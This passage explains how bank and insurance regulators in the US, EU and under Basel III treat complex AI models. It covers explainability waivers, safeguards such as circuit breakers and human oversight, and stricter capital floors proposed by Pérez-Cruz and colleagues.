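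The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because these models are new and changing quickly. The guidance still seems to cover a neural network that scores loan applications, but it does not cover a language model that drafts credit reports. The OCC says the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI. American Banker's *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must meanwhile work out many of the risks of AI, especially agentic AI, for themselves.

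The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists several related documents that the agencies also withdrew, including a handbook for bank examiners. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the handbook's 2021 edition covered models whose soundness is hard to evaluate and called for a decision on whether their explainability was appropriate to their use.

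### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness or price their life and health insurance, but not systems that hedge options. Providers must design a high-risk system so that the organisations using it can interpret its output and people can oversee it. They must also make it suitably accurate and robust, protect it against poisoned data and adversarial examples where relevant, and monitor it after release. A person significantly affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role in them.

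These duties don't require anyone to trace how the model turns an input into an output. The Act explicitly accepts backup and fail-safe plans as a means of robustness. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

### Safeguards in place of explanation

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues go further than most current rules. They propose that regulators allow some complex models that miss the explainability standard, provided the models perform clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. The waiver would cover only models that miss the standard by a limited amount, and regulators would take into account how risky the use is. In return, firms would accept safeguards such as:

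- frequent tests, some by outsiders, of whether outputs stay consistent under varying conditions;
- continuous monitoring, better data management and human oversight;
- circuit breakers, which stop the model automatically in extreme situations;
- readiness to withdraw the model quickly once a flaw appears.

International guidance for insurance supervisors suggests that insurers could limit complex AI to challenging or fine-tuning traditional models. It also suggests that if an AI system isn't reliable under unexpected conditions, insurers should make sure it fails safely or passes the case to a person.

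Most of these safeguards work better against drift and sudden breakdowns than against hidden failures. A network that relies on a shortcut can give consistent outputs and never trip a circuit breaker. Human overseers would notice the shortcut only if they had a reason to doubt the network's answers, such as a control model that disagreed. The condition of clearly better performance is also risky, since a shortcut can produce that result on familiar data. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to compare models on substantially different inputs.

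Under the international Basel III rules, a bank's own models can't reduce its total risk-weighted assets, the figure on which its capital requirement depends, below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. If the standard method gives £100 billion and the bank's models give £60 billion, the bank must use £72.5 billion. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose a stricter floor for complex AI models, which would limit the effect of an error even if nobody ever found it. With an 85% floor, for example, a hidden failure could lower the £100 billion figure by at most £15 billion, but a bank whose models were right to give £60 billion would have to hold capital against £25 billion of risk that isn't there.
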